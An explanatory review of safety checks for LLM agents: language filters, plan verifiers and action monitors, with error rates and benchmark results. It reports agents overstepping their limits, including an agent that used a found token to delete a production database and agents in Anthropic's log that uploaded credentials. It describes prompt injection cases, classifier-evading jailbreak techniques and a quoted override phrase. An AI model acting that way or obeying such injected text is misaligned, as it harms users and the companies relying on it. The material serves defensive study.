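# Layered safety checks for LLM agents: language filters, plan verifiers and action monitors

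## How an LLM agent acts and where its work can be checked

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop and can call tools that change things outside the conversation, such as by editing files, sending mail or running commands on a server. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Farrant reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS later recovered its data.

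Developers try to prevent such accidents with checks at different points of an agent's work. A language filter checks text before the model reads it. A plan verifier checks a whole plan before its first step runs, and an action monitor checks each proposed tool call just before it runs. Some products combine checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers in the company's coding agent, one for what the model reads and one for what it does. Developers hope that one check will catch what another misses. Whether it can depends first on the information available at each point, which depends on how the agent runs.

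### One turn of the loop

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it text, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a description of the machine the agent is working on, and finally the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

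The model then replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model responds with a call to `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` and a working directory as arguments. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt under the same call number, and queries the model again. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle for agents in general, in which each tool's output comes back as new information and the agent can revise its plans in response. A single turn may contain hundreds of such calls.

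The model may plan before it calls a tool, but the plan may not be visible. Codex has an `update_plan` tool that lets the model write down its intended steps, but the loop doesn't require the model to call it. The Codex harness receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. A check that runs on the user's machine therefore can't read some parts of the trajectory (the record of messages, tool calls and results up to a given moment).

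The turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This message is a poor basis for judging the agent, because the real product is the set of changes made by its tool calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in evaluation generally, even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. A safety check therefore has to examine the steps inside the agent's loop.

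### Three places for a check

Suppose an office agent can access a company's mail, contacts and shared folders, and its user asks it to send the accountant a summary of the month's invoices. If nothing goes wrong, the agent lists the files in the invoice folder, opens each one, writes the summary, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.

Checks can sit at three points along this route. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places input filters where an agent perceives, plan verification where it plans, and runtime safeguards such as permission gates where it acts. These checks differ in granularity, the size of what each one evaluates, which can be a piece of text, a whole plan or a single action.

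The language filter runs first. It receives the text and, if the harness passes the information on, the text's origin, since the harness can distinguish what the user typed from what came out of a file. It runs again on every tool result, because each one is new text on its way to the model. However, it has no action to check. When the first invoice arrives, the agent has not yet proposed to send anything. An instruction in that invoice to forward a bank statement could be an attack on the agent or an ordinary note to a bookkeeper, and the harm it might do depends on later tool calls.

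A plan verifier needs a plan, which the loop does not guarantee. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define one as a finite sequence of actions

$$\pi = (a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n)$$

in which every action $a_i$ comes from the agent's set of tools and has a state $s_i$, the situation just before that action runs. (Plans in practice may also branch: if the folder is empty, ask the user.) A safety property $\varphi$ is a formula about the sequence, and the plan is safe if it satisfies $\varphi$. This is the natural place for rules about order and combination. One of their examples is the rule that authentication must precede data access, and a verifier with all the steps side by side can apply it before anything irreversible has happened.

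At that moment, though, only $s_1$ is known, and the later states and many of the arguments are predictions. The office agent may plan to look up the accountant's address and then send the summary, but the plan does not contain the address because the lookup has not run. Each result may also lead the model to change its plan, and approval of the old plan is no evidence that the new one is acceptable.

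The action monitor has the finished call, including the function's name and every argument, and can draw on the trajectory so far, but it does not have the call's result. Dantas and colleagues note that a runtime check can handle plans the agent makes up as it goes, but cannot verify actions the agent has not generated yet. A call can also be exact but uninformative. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for PocketOS's cloud provider Railway, Abdelwahab reproduces the request that deleted the database. It consists of an access token, a function for deleting a storage volume, and the volume's identifier, which is a string of letters and digits. Nothing in the request distinguishes production data from a test copy, so a monitor would have to look up the identifier or treat every volume deletion as dangerous. Either approach requires the request to pass through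 the monitor, and some actions do not.

People can also review a run after it ends, when they have a nearly complete record of it. According to Wang and colleagues, a trace can include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents and the final response. Such a review is useful for audits and for improving the other checks, but it comes too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

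### Where the harm comes from

The same unsafe call can have different causes, which leave different traces in the record. In the simplest case, the user makes a harmful request. In prompt injection, a third party puts instructions for the agent in a document, web page or tool result. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially crafted email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

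An agent can also overstep its task without an attacker's involvement. In what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, the agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes steps the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic's internal log of these incidents includes one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster and one in which an agent attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic finds such actions hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving. In a plain mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what it is dealing with, for example by taking a shared resource for a test resource or somebody else's branch of the code for its own.

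The PocketOS deletion seems to have been both. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to be tied to the live database. Using the token went beyond the task, though deleting that volume looks more like a mistake about what it held. Much of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, but Railway confirms that the agent used the token to make the deletion call and that nobody had told it to delete anything. Crane said the backups were gone, while Railway said they only looked unavailable in its interface. The agent's much-quoted written confession is weak evidence about causes, since a model that has to explain itself afterwards will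 generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Crane also said that his company had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but they did not help. Such rules are more text in the model's input, which it may or may not follow, whereas an action monitor can block a call regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

Anthropic's own list of causes also includes a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, but it leaves out the harmful request. The omission makes some sense because the tool mainly checks whether the user authorised an action. A user who makes a harmful request has authorised the action, so it has to be judged by another standard, such as the law, the employer's policy or the interests of the person who would get hurt.

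Five versions of the invoice task bring these causes down to one desk.

- Case A: The user openly asks for a forgery. The agent is to produce an invoice for work that nobody did and include it in the summary with the real ones.
- Case B: The user's request is honest, but one of the invoice files contains a paragraph addressed to the agent. It tells the agent to mail the company's bank statements to an outside address before it finishes the summary.
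- Case C: The invoice folder also holds a payroll file. The agent packs the folder into an archive, uploads the archive because it is too big to attach, makes the link public so that the accountant can open it, and mails the link. Office workers do each of these things all the time. In this order they put everybody's salary on a public link.
- Case D: The plan is right, down to looking up the accountant's address before sending. In the last call, however, the recipient's address is one the model has invented. It has a believable form and appears nowhere in the contacts or in the mail.
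- Case E: The tool calls are those of the sound run, with the same files, the same summary and the correct address. The user and the accountant intend to use the list of suppliers, amounts and due dates to pose as those suppliers and divert payments. The user may have mentioned this to the agent or kept quiet about it, and the calls are identical either way.

Two incidents in Anthropic's log closely resemble cases C and D. In one, an agent trying to share a script for debugging wrote a command that would have posted it to an external service. In the other, an agent told to "cancel my job" searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

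### Measuring a check

Two error rates describe a single check. The miss rate is the share of unsafe items that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of safe items that it stops:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe items let through}}{\text{all unsafe items}} \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{safe items stopped}}{\text{all safe items}}$$

Anthropic reports the same quantities as false-negative and false-positive rates. Lowering one usually raises the other, since a stricter check misses fewer unsafe cases but flags more safe ones.

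The miss rate and the false-block rate need careful interpretation because unsafe actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them unsafe, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It blocks nine unsafe calls and about a hundred safe ones, so more than 90% of the calls it blocks are safe. The miss rate is also hard to estimate from so few unsafe actions. To test its action monitor, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its staff but only 52 real overeager actions, because each of those required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. One additional miss among the 52 would raise the measured miss rate by almost two percentage points.

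Rates measured over different units, such as plans and calls, are not comparable. A plan verifier with a 1% false-block rate interrupts one sound task in a hundred if it judges each task's plan once. An action monitor with the same rate per call has about a 40% chance of interrupting a sound 50-call task at least once ($1 - 0.99^{50}$, if its errors are independent from call to call).

Neither rate says whether the user got a summary. For that Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate:

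$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks completed correctly with no rule broken on the way}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Because the denominator counts every task, an agent that stops at the first obstacle scores zero, however few rules it breaks. The measure covers only the rules included in the property $\varphi$, so if nobody wrote a rule about payroll data, a run that leaks payroll data can count as a safe success. The measure also assumes that the task should be completed. Harmful requests, such as forging invoices, therefore need a separate measure that counts leaving the task undone as a success.

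## Filters that read the text entering the model

When a language filter flags a text on its way to the model, the harness can either drop the text or stop the task and ask a person. Liu notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) that a filter is the easiest defence against prompt injection to adopt, because it requires no changes to the model or the rest of the agent.

Unlike a separate filter, safety training adjusts the model's own weights so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. The same model both reads the text and determines the response. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call the results of this training embedded rails and contrast them with programmable rails, which a developer writes separately and can change while the system is in use.

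An output filter checks what the model has written, and one classifier can often check both input and output. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Hugging Face's copy of Meta's model card for the classifier of that name, an input filter stops unsafe content early, while an output filter gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised refusals more.

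### From text to a verdict

The simplest filters search for fixed phrases or patterns, such as "ignore your previous instructions". They are fast, and anyone can look up why a text was blocked, but they match only the wording their author foresaw, so an attacker writing ordinary prose can evade them by paraphrasing. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from shell commands. A filter that looks for `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on a machine, misses the command if the attacker stores `rm` in a variable and uses that instead.

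A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Its developers collect texts labelled as harmless or malicious and adjust a small neural network until its scores separate the two groups. A new text $x$ then gets a score $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the filter flags it if

$$p(x) \geq \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold the developer chooses. Raising $\theta$ reduces false blocks and increases misses. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in an 86M and a smaller 22M version, works this way. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a message that opens by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. The classifier can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one.

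The attacks such a classifier catches depend on how its developers defined an attack. Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. According to Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a copy of Meta's model card, Meta dropped the label because it was too broad to be useful. An injection worded as a polite request, with no attempt to override earlier instructions, is therefore outside the classifier's stated scope.

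The third method uses a larger language model as a judge. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a judge built by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard's prompt contains the forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model replies "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated. The probability it assigns to that first word is the score, so developers can set a threshold here too. They can also replace the categories without retraining the model.

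NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit from a few months earlier, used a prompted general-purpose model instead of a fine-tuned one to decide whether a message should pass. In a test on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests, Rebedea and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo with an input and an output check blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones. The model already blocked 93% of the harmful requests without either check, so most of the blocking came from its safety training. They advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone.

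Prompted judges are flexible, but their error rates depend heavily on the prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested four wordings of a judge's prompt on 10,054 texts, a mix of harmless prompts and indirect injections. One wording caught 11% of the injections and wrongly blocked 1.4% of the harmless prompts, while another caught 93% and wrongly blocked 18.9%.

Some newer systems use a linear probe, which computes its score from the activations, the numbers inside the guarded model as it processes the text. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ and computes

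$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since the model computes $h$ anyway, the extra cost is tiny. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the model's own computation. Strictly speaking, a probe judges text while the model reads it rather than beforehand.

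### Filtering the user's request

An agent receives text from its user and from its tools, and a filter has to look for different things in each. The user may ask for something harmful or try a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented defence against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, using examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked this design and found two ways around it. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful question across a harmless-looking computer program and ask the model to put them together, so the input contains no harmful sentence for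 the classifier to detect. An attacker can also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which makes the answer look harmless to a classifier that reads only the output.

Cunningham and colleagues responded by replacing the input classifier with one that reads the prompt and keeps judging the exchange as the model writes its answer. Red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, then tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The final version adds a probe that screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and red-teamers found one serious weakness in roughly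 198,000 attempts.

The new design uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The other gains are harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture probably accounts for little of that fall. The counts of weaknesses are also small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find between three and four weaknesses on average. If attempts are independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

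These classifiers cover a narrow set of catastrophic topics, and Anthropic was able to test them for thousands of hours. General-purpose filters do worse. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 misses 31% of harmful texts and blocks 11% of harmless ones, averaged over 13 hazard categories in English, though Meta measured these rates on model outputs rather than requests. A filter's accuracy also depends on how closely the harmless texts resemble harmful ones. In *Harmful Intent*, Google's ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-block rate when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15 to 31% when the harmless prompts sounded dangerous. WildGuard, another filter, stayed above 97% in both conditions.

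Speed is a smaller problem. *RealGuard* (2026) reports times of 29 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 62 for Llama Guard 4. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, took 792 milliseconds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81 for classifying requests, against 65.5 for Llama Guard 4. RealGuard's own model, which keeps its reasoning in internal activations, scored nearly 83 and took 57 milliseconds.

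### Filtering what the tools return

Prompt injection arrives mostly through tool results, so a filter that screens only the user's messages misses most of it. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) observed that most guard model developers train their models on the inputs and outputs of agent systems, not on what passes between the steps, which includes tool results.

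Liu tested how 15 injection detectors and two prompted judges perform on real tool results. The test material came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model to produce results certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean one. A third benchmark, BIPIA, plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

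The table gives the miss rates for some of these detectors, with each threshold set to stop 1% of the harmless texts. The last column gives the share of attack-free AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, flagged at least one tool result.

| Detector | Misses, AgentDojo | Misses, τ-bench | Misses, BIPIA | Sound tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
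| Wolf Defender | 26.2% | 9.2% | 96.5% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 39.1% | 39.2% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 79.9% | 4.8% | 42.8% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% | 59.8% |

No detector does well on all three benchmarks, and success on one does not reliably predict success on another. The rank correlation between detection on BIPIA and on AgentDojo is 0.01, which means almost no relation. Mozilla.ai had concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. Liu found that PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also contain 53 of the 62 attack texts that he planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard did no better on those 53 attacks (52% detected) than on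 the nine that were absent from its training data (56%). Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of their attack texts in the data he checked for it, but its developers trained it on structured tool results with planted instructions. The form of the training text seems to matter more than the particular attacks.

This may also explain why Prompt Guard 2 does worse on tool results than on direct jailbreaks. The 86M version misses 2.5% of attacks on Meta's private test of direct jailbreaks, at a 1% false-block rate, but 31% to 42% of attacks in tool results. Meta measured delays of 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens for the 86M version and 19 for the 22M version, so either would add less than five seconds to a task with 50 short tool results. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's open-source guardrail system for agents, uses the classifier as one of several scanners.

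Filters often block tool results that are obviously harmless. PIGuard, for example, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's result that read only "Password updated." A detector's false-block rate on one agent benchmark predicts its rate on the other fairly well, but its rate on prose does not predict how often it blocks harmless tool results. The harness can help by passing the filter the source of each text. Sheltron accepts a source label for each text, and labelling τ-bench results as tool results rather than "other" cut its false-block rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

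A false block can prevent a user's task from being completed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests agents that act through a body, such as a robot's, identifies over-blocking as the main cause of lost usefulness on safe tasks. An unguarded agent completed 62% of these tasks. It completed 59% with Llama Guard filtering its text input, but 45% with EMBGuard, which stopped 27% of safe instructions at the planning stage.

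Liu's detection rates are probably too high. He set each threshold on the same harmless texts he used for scoring, and the attacks came from public collections that were not designed to beat any particular detector. Even so, nearly every method did poorly on injections that contain a harmless but unrelated task. Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA's format, the best detector caught 39% of them. The two judges received the user's request along with the tool result, which might have helped them detect unrelated instructions, but they still missed 22% to 46% of injections on the agent benchmarks.

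### When nearly every document is harmless

As with unsafe tool calls, the rarity of hostile documents makes most flags false. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is hostile, and that a filter catches 90% of hostile documents and stops 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 documents it will flag, on average, 0.9 hostile ones and about 100 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged document is hostile is therefore

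$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An office that handles 1,000 documents a day would get about ten false alarms daily and one correct flag about every eleven days, and the person checking them might soon stop looking carefully.

Lowering the miss rate alone hardly helps, since even if the filter caught every hostile document, only about 1 in 100 of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless document in 11,000. Confirming a rate that low requires testing the filter on a great deal of harmless text. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless τ-bench results, but a filter with a true false-block rate of 0.1% would also flag none about one time in five, if its errors are independent.

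False positives matter less if a flag only triggers a closer check. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can flag 5.5% of traffic because a stronger classifier then clears nearly all of it. An agent that reads a public inbox under active attack can also receive far more than one hostile document in 10,000.

### The filter's verdict on the five invoice cases

In case A, the user openly asks for a forged invoice. A filter for harmful requests, such as Llama Guard 4, has a good chance of stopping this request because its categories include fraud. Prompt Guard 2 would probably let the request through, because the user is not trying to override any instructions.

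Injection detectors are meant to catch attacks like Case B, the invoice with a hidden instruction to mail out bank statements. The harness has to run the detector on the file's contents, and whether it catches the instruction then depends on the wording. An explicit "ignore your previous instructions" is easy to catch, but a paragraph that reads like a bookkeeping procedure is much harder. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar attack on ChatGPT, an email about restructuring that listed action items and claimed the user's assistant was fully authorised to process employee profiles. The attack worked half the time in testing.

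In case C, the agent makes the whole folder, including the payroll file, available through a public link. The model reads only harmless texts along the way, namely a list of file names and confirmations that the archive exists and has been uploaded. The harm comes from the order of the actions, which the agent has not yet chosen when the first text arrives. The agent can also archive the payroll file without opening it, in which case the salaries never pass through the filter. A rule that kept payroll data away from the model would miss this leak and would block people with legitimate payroll tasks.

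The invented address in case D is not in the agent's input. The model produces it while writing the last tool call, after the filter has run. Running the same classifier on the call would not help much, because the address looks like any other. As Yang points out about Llama Guard, a text classifier classifies a command by the words around it, not by what the command does. Finding the mistake requires comparing the address with the company's contacts.

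In case E, the user wants the supplier list for a fraud. If the user mentions the fraud, a filter can treat the request like the one in case A. If not, the filter receives the same text that an honest bookkeeper would send, so it cannot block the fraud without also blocking the bookkeeper.

### Whether a strong enough filter would suffice

One could object that these failures are specific to today's filters. Horizon-Labs caught every planted attack on τ-bench at a 1% false-block rate, and filters trained on better data might do as well elsewhere. If hostile text never reached the model, there would be less need to inspect what the model does.

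The companies building agents do not seem to expect filters to solve prompt injection, though it is a reasonable hope. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In OpenAI's experience, filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore tries to limit what a deceived agent can do. For example, if ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate mechanism either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

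Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct prompts that cause harmful behavior and that no filter can distinguish from harmless prompts in a reasonable time. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. The theorem does not show whether any commercial agent runs on such a model, or how often a good filter would fail in an ordinary office. It does rule out a general proof that some external filter will be strong enough for every model.

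The objection fails more clearly on cases C and D, where there was no hostile text to remove. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that any control can evaluate only what passes the point where it is installed. The order of the steps in case C first becomes visible in the plan, if the agent writes one down, and the invented address in case D appears only in the finished tool call.

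## Judging a whole plan with rules, risk scores and model reviewers

A plan verifier can only check a plan that the agent has written down in a fixed format. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a small example, a voice assistant that operates a desktop computer. The language model has to reply with a list of steps, each naming a tool and its parameters, and a short program checks the list before anything runs. The program rejects the whole plan if it has more than eight steps, if any step names a tool outside the eleven permitted ones, or if any parameter contains one of about thirty forbidden patterns, such as `sudo`.

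Such a list differs from a trajectory because none of its calls have run yet. It also differs from the model's free-text reasoning, where the model may say it will check a folder for private content even though no step in the list opens the folder. In that case, the check will never happen. Reasoning can also sway a reviewer. In the robot system of *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), the planner explains how its plan avoids each possible harm, but the system withholds this explanation from the judge so that it cannot persuade the judge to approve a dangerous plan.

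### From a structured plan to a decision

AnovaX can only accept or refuse a plan. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a verifier with four possible responses: it can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back for revision. Its input is a structured plan

$$P = (s_1, \ldots, s_n, c)$$

in which each step $s_i$ has a tool name, arguments and a set of labels. The labels give the kind of side effect (on files, a database, the network or computation), the permissions the step needs and its estimated cost, and mark whether it is irreversible and whether it touches sensitive data. The context $c$ holds the agent's permissions, its remaining budget and earlier tool outputs.

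The labels matter because a tool call alone can reveal little about its effects, as with the request that deleted PocketOS's database. A label marking every volume deletion as irreversible could have helped a verifier flag that request, provided the agent had included the deletion in a plan. But someone has to define the labels for each tool, and NEXUS supports only seven tools so far.

NEXUS applies nine fixed rules to the plan. Six cover missing permissions, irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, network access, budget overruns and suspicious patterns. The other three flag changes that weaken security settings, operations with a very broad scope (such as a wildcard that matches every file), and privileged operations driven by untrusted input. Each violation has a severity of low, medium, high or critical. An argument inspector searches the arguments for credentials, sensitive file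 paths, sensitive database fields and suspicious web addresses, and its findings also count as violations.

Separately, a logistic regression turns nine features of the plan into a risk score $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The features are the number of steps, the numbers of file, database and network steps, the number of different tool categories, the total cost, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. Hossain and colleagues calibrate the score, which means adjusting it so that, for example, about 40% of plans that score 0.4 are unsafe. The score ignores the arguments, so a plan that deletes a scratch file gets the same score as one that deletes the company's only ledger if their labels match.

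NEXUS then goes through the following list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation and $\rho \geq 0.75$: block.
3. One critical violation and $\rho < 0.75$: ask for confirmation.
4. A high-severity violation: ask for confirmation.
5. A medium-severity violation: ask for revision.
6. $\rho \geq 0.70$: ask for confirmation.
7. Anything else: allow.

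Suppose the office agent plans to read the invoices, write the summary and then delete last month's summary to tidy up. Suppose also that this irreversible deletion counts as the plan's only critical violation, and that the plan's risk score is 0.4. Line 1 does not apply because there is only one critical violation, and line 2 does not apply because 0.4 is below 0.75. Line 3 applies, so NEXUS asks the user to confirm. It would have blocked the plan at a score of 0.8, or at any score if the agent also lacked permission to delete files in that folder and this counted as a second critical violation.

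Confirmation helps only if users read what they approve. Revision requires the agent to try again. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* describes the same choice for robots. A guardrail can end the task or report the violation to the planner so that it looks for a safe alternative.

### How well NEXUS separates safe plans from unsafe ones

Hossain and colleagues report most results as F1 scores. Precision is the share of flagged plans that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe plans that the verifier flags, and F1 combines them:

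$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 does not count the safe plans that a verifier correctly lets through, so a verifier can score well by flagging every plan when most of the test plans are unsafe. The last column of the table gives the F1 score for flagging every plan.

| Test | Plans | Unsafe plans | F1, NEXUS | F1, flagging every plan |
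|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test set | 128 | 103 | 0.949 | 0.892 |
| R-Judge | 564 | about 300 | 0.861 | about 0.70 |
| NEXUS-Stress | 200 | 165 | 0.881 | 0.904 |
| AgentHarm | 352 | 176 | 0.591 | 0.667 |

On the synthetic set, NEXUS flagged 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones. These counts give an F1 of 0.965, slightly higher than the reported 0.949. NEXUS chose the correct response out of four for 64% of the plans, compared with 37% for the rules alone. The whole gain comes from 35 plans where the rules would have asked for confirmation and the risk score correctly changed this to a block. The score did not help find any more unsafe plans.

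The test conditions were favorable because Hossain and colleagues generated nearly all of the plans from nine templates, which they used for both training and testing. They treat the results as upper bounds. Their training, validation and test sets total 491 plans, but the benchmark contains only 428, so some plans must be in more than one set. The evidence for the argument inspector is also inconsistent. By one measure, the rules alone caught only three of 19 plans involving sensitive data, and adding the inspector caught all 19. By another, the rules alone missed just six unsafe plans in the entire test set.

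NEXUS-Stress is harder because Hossain and colleagues wrote its plans without matching the vocabulary of the rules. NEXUS flagged 13 of 20 harmless plans that looked suspicious, and it sent none back for revision, though 40 plans needed it. Its reported recall of 94% conflicts with the 21% of unsafe plans it reportedly allowed in the same test. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, reached an F1 of 0.956 on these plans and chose the right response for 56% of them, compared with 44% for NEXUS. GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds per plan, and NEXUS takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

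R-Judge provides the best evidence for NEXUS, because other researchers built it. It contains recorded agent runs with safety labels, and Hossain and colleagues converted the recorded actions into plans. The recorded calls already had their final arguments, which a real plan may lack. NEXUS had an F1 of 0.861, against 0.849 for the rules alone. It caught seven more unsafe records than the rules did, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.077$). On the records that yielded real plans, its F1 was 0.832; the rest contained only dialogue. Without a check for permanent grants of access, NEXUS would have scored 0.848. That check matches an R-Judge record in which the user wanted to let a guest through a smart lock between 2 and 3 pm and the agent granted permanent access.

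On AgentHarm, NEXUS hardly separates harmful tasks from harmless ones. The benchmark pairs 176 harmful tasks with 176 harmless ones that often use the same tools. NEXUS had a reported precision of 0.508 and recall of 0.705, which means it flagged about 70% of the harmful plans and 68% of the harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues gave NEXUS the tools for each task but not the user's request, and the purpose of a task is mostly in the request. They conclude that any verifier limited to the plan's structure will fail on such pairs. The test may slightly understate how much a verifier could learn from a plan, because they built the steps from lists of tool names, whereas a complete plan to send a threatening letter might include the letter among its arguments.

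The synthetic set also includes nine cases of multi-step escalation, where harm builds up over several turns of a conversation and each turn has its own plan. NEXUS scored 0.500 on them, which corresponds to catching three of the nine. The other six were its only misses. In a typical example, the agent reads a sensitive file in one turn, summarises it in the next and sends the summary to an outside address in the third. The last plan is an ordinary network request, so it breaks no rule.

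Hossain and colleagues then gave NEXUS a memory of the sensitive items the agent has seen during the session, the permissions it has collected, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total spending. They tested it on 120 sessions that they wrote themselves. NEXUS detected the critical turn in all 95 sessions that had one and raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions. Without the memory, it had detected none of the 95 because it lacked the necessary information. The test sessions closely match the four things NEXUS tracks, so real ones will probably be harder.

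### Language models as plan reviewers

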